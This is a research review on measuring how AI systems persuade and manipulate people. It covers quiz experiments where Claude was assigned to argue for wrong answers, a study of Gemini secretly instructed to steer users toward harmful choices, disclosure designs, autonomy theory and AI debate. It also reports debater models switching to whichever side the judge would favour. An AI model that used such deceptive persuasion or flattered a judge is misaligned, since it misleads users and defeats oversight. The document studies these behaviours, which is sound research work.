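*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary persuasion than the debate studies, in which judges heard both sides or questioned a consultant at length. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz that paid for right answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question. The partner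 was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding. Quiz-takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful and their partner could be a person or an AI.

| Partner | Accuracy when steered to the right answer | Accuracy when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, which serves as the baseline in place of a first answer. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against the truth. The larger drop doesn't show that people were more open to falsehood, because accuracy could rise by only about 30 points but could fall by 70. If nobody moved against Claude's advice, it corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and spoiled about 22%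 of those that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). This 19-point difference is comparable with the differences between update rates in the debate studies. Human persuaders corrected 26% and spoiled 11% by the same calculation.

The gain from truthful persuasion is uncertain because two of the paper's figures conflict. Liu and colleagues report that when Claude argued for the right answer, people followed it on 88.6% of questions but were right on only 82.4%. Following Claude on these questions means answering correctly, so accuracy should have been at least 88.6%. With either figure, people who got an even mix of true and false advice from Claude did about as well as people who worked alone. This agrees with the consultancy results, in which a single advocate who was right half the time changed many answers without improving accuracy.

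A follow-up used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced some of the questions, but the pattern was similar. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion.

Because each person answered ten questions, the researchers could also check whether people became more careful over time. When Claude argued for wrong answers, people followed it less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for right answers, there was no clear decline. People did not become more careful with human persuaders, who had been less persuasive to begin with. The improvement with Claude would be hard to detect in a study where each person has only one conversation.

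### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is measured across a group of judges, or across many questions answered by one judge. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they handled between them. This suggests real skill, although selecting the best two after the results were known overstates it. But their record doesn't show whether a judge reached any single verdict for good reasons.

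The researchers who read transcripts looked for the causes of wrong verdicts, so they could easily have missed right verdicts reached for bad reasons. Michael and colleagues' results with GPT-4 as the consultant hint at such verdicts. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so a judge could infer from a clumsy argument which side the researchers had assigned to it. The judge could then choose the right answer without finding good evidence for it in the story, which would probably not work against a model that lied well.

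The answer key can also be wrong. Michael and colleagues' debaters, who had read the stories, rated about 10% of the questions as completely ambiguous and thought that the official answer to another 3% was wrong. If a share e of the key is wrong, and those errors have nothing to do with how judges answer, then

measured change in accuracy = true change × (1 − 2e).

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a true gain of 10 points would look like 8. Errors in the key that the debaters share are worse, because judges persuaded of the same mistake count as having improved.

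Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from published sources, and no experts checked them. One general statement was that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, and the researchers classed judges who thought this had not yet been achieved as starting with a false belief. Whether those judges were wrong depends on what counts as an organ. The researchers used the general statements only to group judges, not to score them, but they wrote the scored statements by the same process.

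Michael and colleagues told judges to resolve ambiguous questions by working out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. That is fair in an experiment, but someone using an AI system outside one is not trying to guess an author's intentions. Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading of an unclear question would then depend on the user's own reasons for asking it, including their goals and values. A debater could win by persuading the user to accept a reading that leads to an answer against their own interests, and the answer could still be correct under that reading.

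## Asking again after people learn how they were persuaded

Ana's question about elephants has no answer key, so a researcher can't score her change of mind as right or wrong. But the researcher can tell her how the AI tried to persuade her and then ask her to rate the statement again. This is the closest belief ratings come to measuring endorsement. If she goes back towards 80, she has in effect withdrawn some of the change. If she stays at 60, she may approve of how the AI changed her view, though there are other explanations.

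### Three ratings and two comparison groups

The full design has five steps.

1. The participant rates a statement.
2. An AI tries to persuade them.
3. They rate the statement again.
4. The researcher discloses how the AI tried to persuade them, including its aim, its instructions and any false claims.
5. They rate the statement a third time.

Some of the people who talked with the persuasive AI should read something unrelated at step 4 and get the disclosure only after their third rating. Without this group, the researcher can't separate the effect of disclosure from the ordinary fading of persuasion. The control group has a neutral chat. Here is an invented example.

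| Group | First rating | Second rating | Third rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, then disclosure | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Persuasion, no disclosure yet | 80 | 60 | 63 |
| Neutral chat | 80 | 77 | 77 |

Disclosure raised the third rating by 72 − 63 = 9 points. Without the no-disclosure group, a researcher would think disclosure caused the full 12-point rise from 60 to 72. At the third rating, the effect of persuasion was 63 − 77 = −14 points without disclosure and 72 − 77 = −5 points with it, so disclosure removed 9 of the 14 points, or 64% of the effect.

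The 5 points that remained could reflect a view that people hold for good reasons, or one they can't give up. The 9 points that disappeared may have depended on deception, or people may just have reacted against learning that an AI had set out to persuade them.

Researchers who also want participants to report their reasons should ask for them before revealing how the participants were persuaded. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers revealed a chatbot's hidden conversational strategies in stages, because knowing about them could have changed participants' accounts of what had happened.

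### Choosing again after the reveal

One AI experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, comes close to this design but uses a choice instead of a belief rating. Book shoppers chose between the book and a dollar twice, before and after learning which books the researchers had secretly promoted.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Change in the share keeping their book (percentage points) |
|---|---|
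| A search page listed them first | −1.2 (not significant) |
| A chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | −3.2 |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | About −5 |

About a third of shoppers had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of those who kept it later gave it up. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as a reaction against manipulation, and note that most people stood by their choice. But the fall was well over half as large with the neutral chatbot, which did no persuading, so much of the reaction may have been to a chatbot having any commercial motive. The averages also include people whose book was not sponsored, who had less reason to reconsider. They made up about two in five of those who met the openly enthusiastic chatbot.

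Another group had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start, yet the share keeping their book also fell by 5.0 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, gave these people more information than the labels had. It may also have revealed what the researchers thought of the chatbot, in which case some of the fall was a demand effect.

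### An adviser with a hidden aim

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) disclosed an AI's methods both during and after the conversation. 488 Americans sought advice from a version of Google's Gemini secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled manipulative replies and let people open an explanation of each tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

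Belief moved 15.3 points towards the AI's objective without the labels and 3.3 points with them. Participants were randomly assigned, so the 12-point difference is good evidence that the labels worked. The paper's headline figure of a 78% reduction is less certain because no group had a neutral conversation. Participants chose from topics on which they had given low ratings, so regression to the mean would have raised ratings in both groups. If it added 3 points to each group's change, the labels removed nearly all of the persuasion (12 of 12.3 points).

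After the second belief rating, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the manipulative instructions and the hidden aim, and asked them to judge the advice again on scales from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Without labels, before and after the reveal | With labels, before and after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
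| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

By the end both groups knew the AI's aim, but those who had learned of it late still had a higher opinion of the advice. Their first impression may have lasted after the reasons for it were gone. But the groups' experiences also differed in other ways. The labelled group had seen tactics pointed out phrase by phrase, and the AI had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so the two groups may have received different advice.

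Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their belief a third time, after the reveal. They did ask whether the AI's hidden aim was morally wrong, but the paper does not report the answers. That question also concerned the aim, and someone could condemn the aim but still be glad of some of the advice. Participants also wrote about whether and why their opinion had changed, but the paper does not analyse these accounts, which could have been compared with the ratings.

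### Warnings before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested disclosure before the conversation instead of after it. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some first read a warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

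The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale. So they probably didn't work by making people distrust AI in general, though they may have made people distrust the conversation they were about to have.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) separates the effect of knowing that a persuader is an AI from the effect of knowing what it is trying to do. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Attitudes moved 12.6 points with no disclosure and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added little information because 98% to 99% of people in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI. When the label also gave the chatbot's aim and instructions, attitudes moved only 6.3 points. Those instructions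 included an order to hide the aim, so people may have been reacting to the concealment, but Orchinik and Rand found a similar reduction with a general warning that mentioned no such order.

How people respond to a warning is weak evidence of how they would respond if they learned the same thing afterwards. People who expect persuasion can argue back as they listen, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that participants who had seen the instructions reported doing this more. They may never have formed the belief that a later disclosure would have to change.

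The smaller shift also doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were bad. A true fact about a policy is still true after the listener reads the chatbot's instructions. But the listener can sensibly give a one-sided case less weight, since an advocate will leave out whatever doesn't help.

### Judging the method apart from its effect

In the same experiment, people who had seen the instructions rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than those who had seen only the label. They also rated the campaign's methods 0.3 points less acceptable. The chatbot was identical for everyone, so how manipulated people feel depends partly on what they are told about the conversation.

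Earlier in the year, the same two researchers had studied how people judge such methods when nobody tries to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to consider a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about and might contact them about it. The study randomly varied whether the described contact would be a person or a chatbot, and whether it would aim to inform or to persuade.

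| Change on a seven-point scale | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, if the contact is an AI | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Acceptability, if the aim is to persuade | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Threat to freedom, if the contact is an AI | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Threat to freedom, if the aim is to persuade | +0.87 | +0.79 |

Using an AI made outreach less acceptable by about as much as trying to persuade did. Both also made people see more of a threat to their freedom, but AI use had a much smaller effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people see a machine as the wrong sort of agent for political persuasion. However, using an AI did not make people measurably less willing to take part, so they can disapprove of a method and still expose themselves to its influence.

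These judgements are about a practice in general, and a person may judge their own case differently. Ana could think campaigns shouldn't use chatbots but approve of how one changed her view of zoos.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The main difficulty with asking again is belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. They then revealed that they had assigned the results at random in advance. The students, and observers who had watched the task and the debriefing, partly kept their impressions of the students' ability. A fuller "process" debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist, generally removed the students' mistaken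 views of themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended this to beliefs about the world. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful one preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. Some students then learned that the researchers had invented both cases. Everyone estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new dilemmas. The table shows results from the second experiment, given as the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

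| | Cases favoured risk | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Wrote an explanation of the pattern, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Disclosure removed just over half of the gap. Among students who had first explained the pattern in writing, the gap after disclosure was nearly twice as large as among those who had not, though each average comes from only ten people. An explanation such as "bold firefighters save more lives" still sounds plausible after the example behind it is discredited. Conversations with an AI may have a similar effect, because they often lead people to put arguments into their own words.

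The students understood and accepted the disclosure, but still thought the pattern they had seen was correct. One who had read the cases favouring risk told the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". That student would presumably have endorsed the new belief if asked, and students who had read the opposite cases were just as satisfied with their own belief.

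Anderson and colleagues concede that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after learning that the example behind it was invented, since the example may remind someone of real evidence. One student's surviving belief therefore doesn't show whether the student has good reason to hold it or has just failed to revise it. The gap between the groups does show that something went wrong, because chance decided which of two opposite beliefs each student was led to hold.

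How much belief survives also depends on what the disclosure contains. Greenspan and Loftus (2022), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found that a debriefing eliminated the effect of misinformation when it explicitly named and described the false information. They also note that standard debriefings in early research generally failed to correct people completely. If a researcher tells Ana only that the AI was "persuasive", she may keep her rating because she has learned too little to reconsider it, and the researcher may mistake this for endorsement.

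Feelings can persist too. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta reports that people were in a worse mood after other players appeared to leave them out of a virtual ball game, and that a debriefing designed to be especially effective did not help. Ben may likewise still feel warmly towards the AI after learning that its flattery was a tactic.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

If people give up a belief only because they distrust AI, they should do so even when the AI behaved well. A researcher can test this by having an AI persuade some people honestly and others deceptively, then telling each group how it was persuaded. For example, one AI could give accurate facts in favour of zoos, while another that is equally persuasive invents its facts.

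| What the AI did | Third rating without disclosure | Third rating with disclosure | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave accurate facts | 63 | 66 | +3 |
| Invented its facts | 63 | 75 | +12 |

In this invented example, people moved back 3 points even when the AI had been honest, so the other 9 points can be attributed to the deception. If both disclosures had raised ratings by 12 points, the return towards 80 would not be evidence that deception mattered. The neutral chatbot in the bookshop experiment allows part of this comparison, although there was still a hidden commercial motive. Adding human persuaders, and disclosing their instructions too, would separate distrust of AI from dislike of persuaders in general.

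To find out whether a belief is stuck, the researcher could instead follow Anderson and colleagues and randomly assign the AI to argue for or against zoos. If the AI invented everything it said, and everyone learns this, the two groups should end up with about the same average rating. If its claims were true, the groups could reasonably still differ, because they have learned different facts. In that case, the researcher could show everyone both sets of arguments before the third rating. Any remaining gap would depend on which side people happened to hear first, and few people would accept that as a reason for a moral view.

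A researcher could also explain belief perseverance to a random half of the participants, as Ross and colleagues did in their process debriefing. If those participants' ratings then moved further back, some of the surviving belief had probably persisted for this reason. The explanation might also make people overcorrect and drop a view they had good reason to hold. Giving it to people who had talked with the honest AI would help detect overcorrection, since they have no deception to correct for.

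These comparisons require an accurate description of how the AI persuaded people, which can be hard to get. Smith and colleagues could label tactics because they had the AI plan each one before it replied. When two of them labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. A researcher can show Ana the AI's instructions, but may not know which tactics it used on her or which worked.

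Even if the description is perfect, Ana's third rating is still about elephants. She could stay at 60 because the breeding figures are true, whether she is glad to have learned them or resents that the AI hid its aim from her.

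## Endorsement and moral questions without known answers

A researcher who wants to know whether Ana approves of how the AI changed her view has to ask her about the AI's methods as well as about elephants. Her approval could matter as evidence that the AI used sound methods, or it could be part of what makes the new view her own, as a patient's consent is part of what makes an operation permissible.

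If a fact-checker finds that everything the AI told Ana was accurate and relevant, that finding may be better evidence about the AI's methods than her approval. But if her approval is part of what makes the view hers, no measurement can replace it. Similarly, a hospital that could predict with 99% accuracy which patients would agree to an operation would still have to ask them, because a prediction doesn't give the hospital their permission.

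Endorsement is weaker evidence the more often people endorse unsound methods. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half the participants to an honest AI and half to a manipulative one, tells everyone how their AI behaved, and asks whether they approve. If 80% approve of the honest AI and 20% of the manipulative one, then 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%, of those who approve had talked with the honest AI. If 75% approve of the manipulative AI, the figure is 80 ÷ (80 + 75), or 52%, barely more than the half of all participants who were assigned to the honest AI. Approval may be even weaker evidence before people learn what the AI did. In the conspiracy experiments, participants thought the AI that argued for the conspiracy had the stronger arguments.

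### When a view is someone's own

According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the most influential account of what makes a desire a person's own. In his account, the person must want the desire to lead them to act, and must be satisfied with wanting that. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt describes this addict as moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College course notes). A second addict, who has the same craving and is content to be moved by it, acts on a desire of his own.

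The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on accounts of this kind, it doesn't matter where the attitudes came from. If Ben has no reservations about wanting his new view of zoos to guide what he does, the view is his even though flattery produced it.

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and asks how a person came to have a desire. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. They amount to the following:

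1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The person's self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

These conditions separate Ana from Ben. Ana probably would not have resisted if she had noticed facts about breeding programmes changing her view, but Ben probably would have resisted if he had noticed how the flattery was affecting him.

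Christman requires only that the person not resist the process that changed their view, which is a weaker condition than approval. Most people absorbed much of their morality from their parents without approving of the process, and few of them reject it. A researcher who follows Christman should therefore ask "do you object to how the AI changed your view?" rather than "do you approve?". If 50% of people approve, 20% object and 30% don't mind either way, 80% pass when asked whether they object, but only 50% pass when asked whether they approve.

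The first condition is also partly hypothetical, so Ana's answer is only evidence of whether she would have resisted. The reactions of similar people who see the method at work could also help to establish this. Her answer is even less useful for the other two conditions. If the AI hurried her so that she never stopped to think, she may not have noticed.

Both accounts concern desires, but a moral view of zoos also includes beliefs, such as beliefs about whether breeding programmes work. Christman (1993) acknowledged in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, that the focus on desires had been narrow. The difference matters because a belief, unlike a craving, can be false, and Ben could be perfectly content with a false belief about breeding programmes.

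### When approval is not enough

Suppose a surgeon secretly operates on a third person, Cara, and implants the conviction that zoos are fine, along with wholehearted approval of both the conviction and the operation. Cara meets Frankfurt's conditions. Cyr describes cases like this as a popular objection to Frankfurt's account, and gives the example of someone brainwashed into thinking that a heinous deed is the best thing to do. Cara may also meet Christman's first condition, since she wouldn't have resisted the operation if she had known about it and already had the implanted approval.

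Mele and others hold that the problem in such cases is that the manipulation bypasses the person's own capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as the capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Cara's approval can't fix this problem, because the surgeon produced it by bypassing those same capacities.

Mele also pointed out that Christman's third condition covered only the person's reflection on how the desire developed. Christman agreed in correspondence that the person should also be minimally rational now. In a persuasion study, a view Ana formed thoughtfully in March could therefore stop being fully her own by June if she can no longer reconsider it.

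Approval may not be necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's autonomy entry points out that weak-willed people are responsible for what they do even though they act against their own judgement. Similarly, Ana could disapprove of the AI's methods but check the breeding figures herself and find them sound. Her view would then rest on her own inquiry, and it would be odd to say the view wasn't hers just because she still resented the conversation that prompted it.

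### Defining manipulation

Definitions of manipulation mostly concern what the persuader does, so a researcher can apply them without asking whether the person being persuaded approves. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. For example, Ben's fear of losing a companion doesn't suit a discussion of elephants.

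Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, though these are hard to miss. Noggle's account covers guilt trips, because they produce excessive guilt, but does not easily cover plain nagging. Other philosophers therefore count some kinds of pressure as manipulation, for example when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise.

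These definitions are harder to apply to moral questions. Suppose the AI shows Ana a photograph of an elephant pacing in a small enclosure. Whether her distress suits the situation is part of what the two sides disagree about. One side would say that the photograph exploits her feelings, and the other that it shows her what is at stake. Noggle avoids this dispute by defining manipulation as an attempt to produce a state of mind that is faulty by the persuader's own ideals. When the persuader is an AI system, it is unclear whether those ideals would be the developer's, those of the person who wrote its instructions, or the AI's own, if it has any.

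Hidden influence is easier to study because researchers can check what people noticed without deciding who is right about a moral question, such as whether zoos are acceptable. In one study, most people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant did not notice its slant. But checking only for hidden influence would miss an AI that openly nagged someone until they gave in.

Some philosophers tie manipulation to reasons instead. Massimo Renzo, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, thinks someone manipulates a person by interfering with their efforts to respond to reasons so that they do the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, Ben's case would be manipulation even if zoos are morally acceptable. So even knowing the correct answer to every moral question would not be enough to show that a change of view was free of manipulation.

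Shakespeare's *Othello* shows why it helps to separate whether a person was manipulated from whether the resulting view or action is their own. Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. The encyclopedia's manipulation entry uses Iago as a clear example of a manipulator, while its autonomy entry argues that the killing is still Othello's own action. If both are right, Ben could have a complaint against the AI and still be responsible for the view it gave him.

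### Who approves of the approval?

Suppose the AI also convinced Ben that friends ought to flatter each other when they discuss ethics. Ben learns everything the AI did and approves. His approval may come from the same manipulation, so a researcher could ask whether he approves of his approval. But the manipulation could also have produced that answer, and every later one. This is the regress objection to using endorsement to identify a person's own views.

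*Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson, 2008) distinguishes structural replies, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, such as Christman's and Mele's. Frankfurt's later condition of satisfaction is structural. A person is satisfied if they have no objection at some higher level, and this ends the regress because an absence of objections doesn't need further approval. But it doesn't exclude manipulation, because a thorough manipulator would also remove the objections.

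The procedural reply places conditions on how the person came to have the attitude. These would rule out attitudes instilled by a thorough manipulator, but someone has to say which kinds of reasoning make a view one's own and which undermine it. The encyclopedia's autonomy entry points out that this is very hard to do without relying on the idea of self-government that the conditions were meant to explain. The entry also considers stopping the regress at the desire to govern oneself, which nobody could disown. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it can't distinguish the actions they govern from those they don't.

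Sarah Buss and Peter Railton concluded from the regress that philosophers should stop explaining autonomy by endorsement or deliberation. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* replies with a theory that bases autonomy on people's nature as rational and reflective beings. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin 2014) defends Gary Watson's view that a person's judgements about what is worth doing represent their point of view. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

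Researchers can still test how easily approval shifts by randomly assigning people to hear about the AI's methods from the AI, a neutral researcher or a critic of such methods. If 70% approve after the AI's account and 40% after the critic's, approval depends heavily on who describes the methods. If the figures are 58% and 55%, it is less likely that the AI planted the approval, though still possible.

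### Trusting judges who did well on facts

When a moral question has no known answer, researchers can rely on judges who have done well on questions that do. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying AI debate this way. They wanted to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, but recognised that nobody could measure whether it had worked there. They suggested starting in simple areas where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't, then moving to complex questions that involve values.

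Irving and Askell were encouraged by research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" of a similar kind. They also said experiments would have to test whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Expertise often doesn't carry over, but they thought skill at evaluating arguments might.

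Researchers can partly test whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another. Suppose judges' scores on debates about fiction and debates about science correlate at 0.6. Judges who score one standard deviation above the mean on fiction would then be expected to average 0.6 standard deviations above it on science. Researchers could add debates about history, law and disputed medical evidence to see whether the correlation holds as the questions get closer to ethics. But they can't measure the correlation with ethics itself, because there are no scores for moral verdicts.

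Trusting these judges on Ana's question means assuming that the same skill works in moral debates. In the experiments with hidden stories, judges did well largely because debaters showed them verified quotations. Two people who disagree about elephants in zoos may accept the same facts about breeding, lifespan and enclosure size, in which case no quotation will settle their disagreement. Irving asked in Quanta Magazine what debaters know more about than the judge. In the hidden-story experiments, they knew the text. A debater on a moral question might know more facts or more arguments than the judge, but may not know any better which consideration should weigh most.

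Debate is also supposed to work because lies are hard to defend. In a moral debate, both sides can be sincere and accurate, so there may be no lie to expose. Judges may also be less impartial, since many people care about animals but few care whether a character in a science-fiction story was telling the truth. Irving and Askell thought debate might make good judges better and biased ones worse. The same person could judge debates about stories well enough but be too biased to judge debates about animals.

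Measuring a judge's accuracy also requires a right answer. For questions that people can't answer reliably, Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer as the one a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. They expect some disagreements to remain even then. Two excellent judges could therefore reach opposite verdicts on zoos and both be correct by this definition, so agreement among judges would not replace an answer key.

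A more modest version of the proposal is easier to defend. Irving and Askell note that a comparison between two procedures may carry over from factual to moral questions even if neither procedure's accuracy does. On factual questions, judges gave up fewer right answers in debates than in consultancies, and a one-sided advocate can also leave things out when the question is moral. So it is reasonable to prefer debate for moral questions without claiming to know how often it leads to the right view. Irving and Askell also recommend giving up on questions that people can't judge well, and training AI systems not to pretend to answer them.

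### AI debates over subjective questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which preceded their study of human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried debate on questions without an answer key. They used moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether human-level AI threatens humanity. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who won, with no human judges, and GPT-5-chat compared the quality of individual arguments.

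Carro and colleagues found each debater's own position by asking every question five times. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145 of the 300. In the debates, models won more often when they argued for the position they had originally given.

The judge may have favored sincere arguments because it shared the debaters' positions, not because sincere arguments are more convincing. Many of the dilemmas had an option that most AI models would probably prefer, so a debater arguing for that option would be defending its own position and also telling the judge what the judge already thought. Having each model argue both sides made the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this problem. Researchers could remove it by taking questions on which two debaters disagree, having both argue for the same side,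 and checking whether the one that agrees with that side wins more often.

The judge tended to pick the same position on a question whichever model argued for it, which suggests that its own leanings affected its verdicts. The table compares this consistency with the agreement that random verdicts would produce, assuming that agreement means the share of verdicts for the more common position.

| Procedure | Verdicts per question | Agreement | Expected from random verdicts |
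|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Another possibility is that one side had better arguments on many questions. An answer key could help separate these explanations on factual questions, but these questions had none, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the judge's accuracy.

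Two other results give reason for caution about measuring argument quality directly. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in most pairings, and speaking order can't be a good reason for a moral verdict. GPT-5-chat also rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when models argued against their own position, although models lost more often when they did so. Scoring argument quality would therefore have favoured the less persuasive arguments. However, different models judged the debates and rated the arguments, so the mismatch may only reflect differences between those two models.

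Before some debates, Carro and colleagues also told the debater about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its position, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour. An AI that did this with Ana would argue for whatever she already believed. Her ratings would show little change, even though the AI had made her more certain.

### Swapping the sides

To measure how much people's moral views depend on which side an AI argues, a researcher can randomly assign the AI to argue for position A with some people and position B with others. Suppose the first group moves 14 points towards A and the second moves 10 points towards B, or +14 and −10 if movement towards A counts as positive.

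average shift towards A = (14 − 10) ÷ 2 = 2

persuader's pull = (14 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12

The two numbers reproduce the results, since 2 + 12 = 14 and 2 − 12 = −10. The AI moved people 12 points towards whichever side it took, on top of a 2-point movement towards A that happened either way. If people would have drifted 1 point towards A without any persuasion, that drift is part of the 2 and doesn't affect the 12, so the researcher can estimate the pull without a neutral control group.

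The 2-point average shift may reflect how much room people have to move rather than which side has the better arguments. Suppose people start at 42 on a scale where 100 means full agreement with A, and the AI always moves them 24% of the way to the end it argues for. It moves them 0.24 × 58 = 14 points when it argues for A and 0.24 × 42 = 10 points when it argues for B. These average to a 2-point shift toward A, which comes entirely from where people started.

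The shift may also reflect the audience's values. People who love animals will probably respond more to arguments against zoos, and an audience of zookeepers could produce a 2-point shift the other way. The AI may argue better for one side, as the models did for their own positions in the debates over subjective questions. A researcher can reduce these problems by recruiting audiences with opposite leanings, comparing people who start equally far from the two ends of the scale, and using several AI models.

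The conspiracy experiments that assigned an AI to argue for or against a theory show that the average shift in belief can be misleading. For three of the five model versions that could invent evidence, the average shift was slightly towards believing the conspiracy, although most of the theories were false. The shift towards the AI's assigned side ranged from about 12 to 21 points.

A large pull shows that people's answers after a one-sided conversation depend heavily on which AI they talked to. ChatGPT's inconsistent advice had such an effect on verdicts in the bridge dilemma. A large pull doesn't prove manipulation, though, because people who hear different true facts can reasonably reach different views.

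### Counterarguments, rewording and similar cases

If the pull comes from hearing only one side, it should shrink when people also hear the other. To test this, the researcher can give everyone the best available counterargument and ask again. If people who heard A's case and then B's end at 51, and people who heard them in the opposite order end at 53, the order hardly affected their views. If the two groups end at 44 and 60, they are mostly following whoever spoke last, as the AI judge tended to do. The test depends on the quality of the counterargument, and on a moral question each side should probably choose its own argument.

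Rewording the statement is a simpler check. If Ana marks 60 for "it is wrong to keep elephants in zoos", she should mark about 40 for "it is acceptable to keep elephants in zoos". If she marks 60 for both, she may just tend to agree with whatever she reads. The encyclopedia's manipulation entry gives the example of patients who are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. A view that depends on how the question is worded is not yet settled, whatever caused it. But consistent answers don't show that a view is well reasoned, because a fanatic could easily give them too.

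The researcher could also check whether Ana applies her new view to similar cases. If breeding programmes persuaded her to accept elephants in zoos, she should be less accepting of a zoo without one and more open to zoos keeping other endangered animals. If her view changed only for the zoo the AI described, the breeding figures may not have been her real reason.

Irving and Askell describe a related test for questions whose right answer is only partly known. In an experiment they cite, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs that were identical except for names that sounded white or African American, and the names affected how many replies the CVs received. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to hire, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Similarly, a researcher could check whether Ana's opinion of a zoo changes with the nationality of its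 owner. Such a test can expose a bad reason without showing which answer is right.

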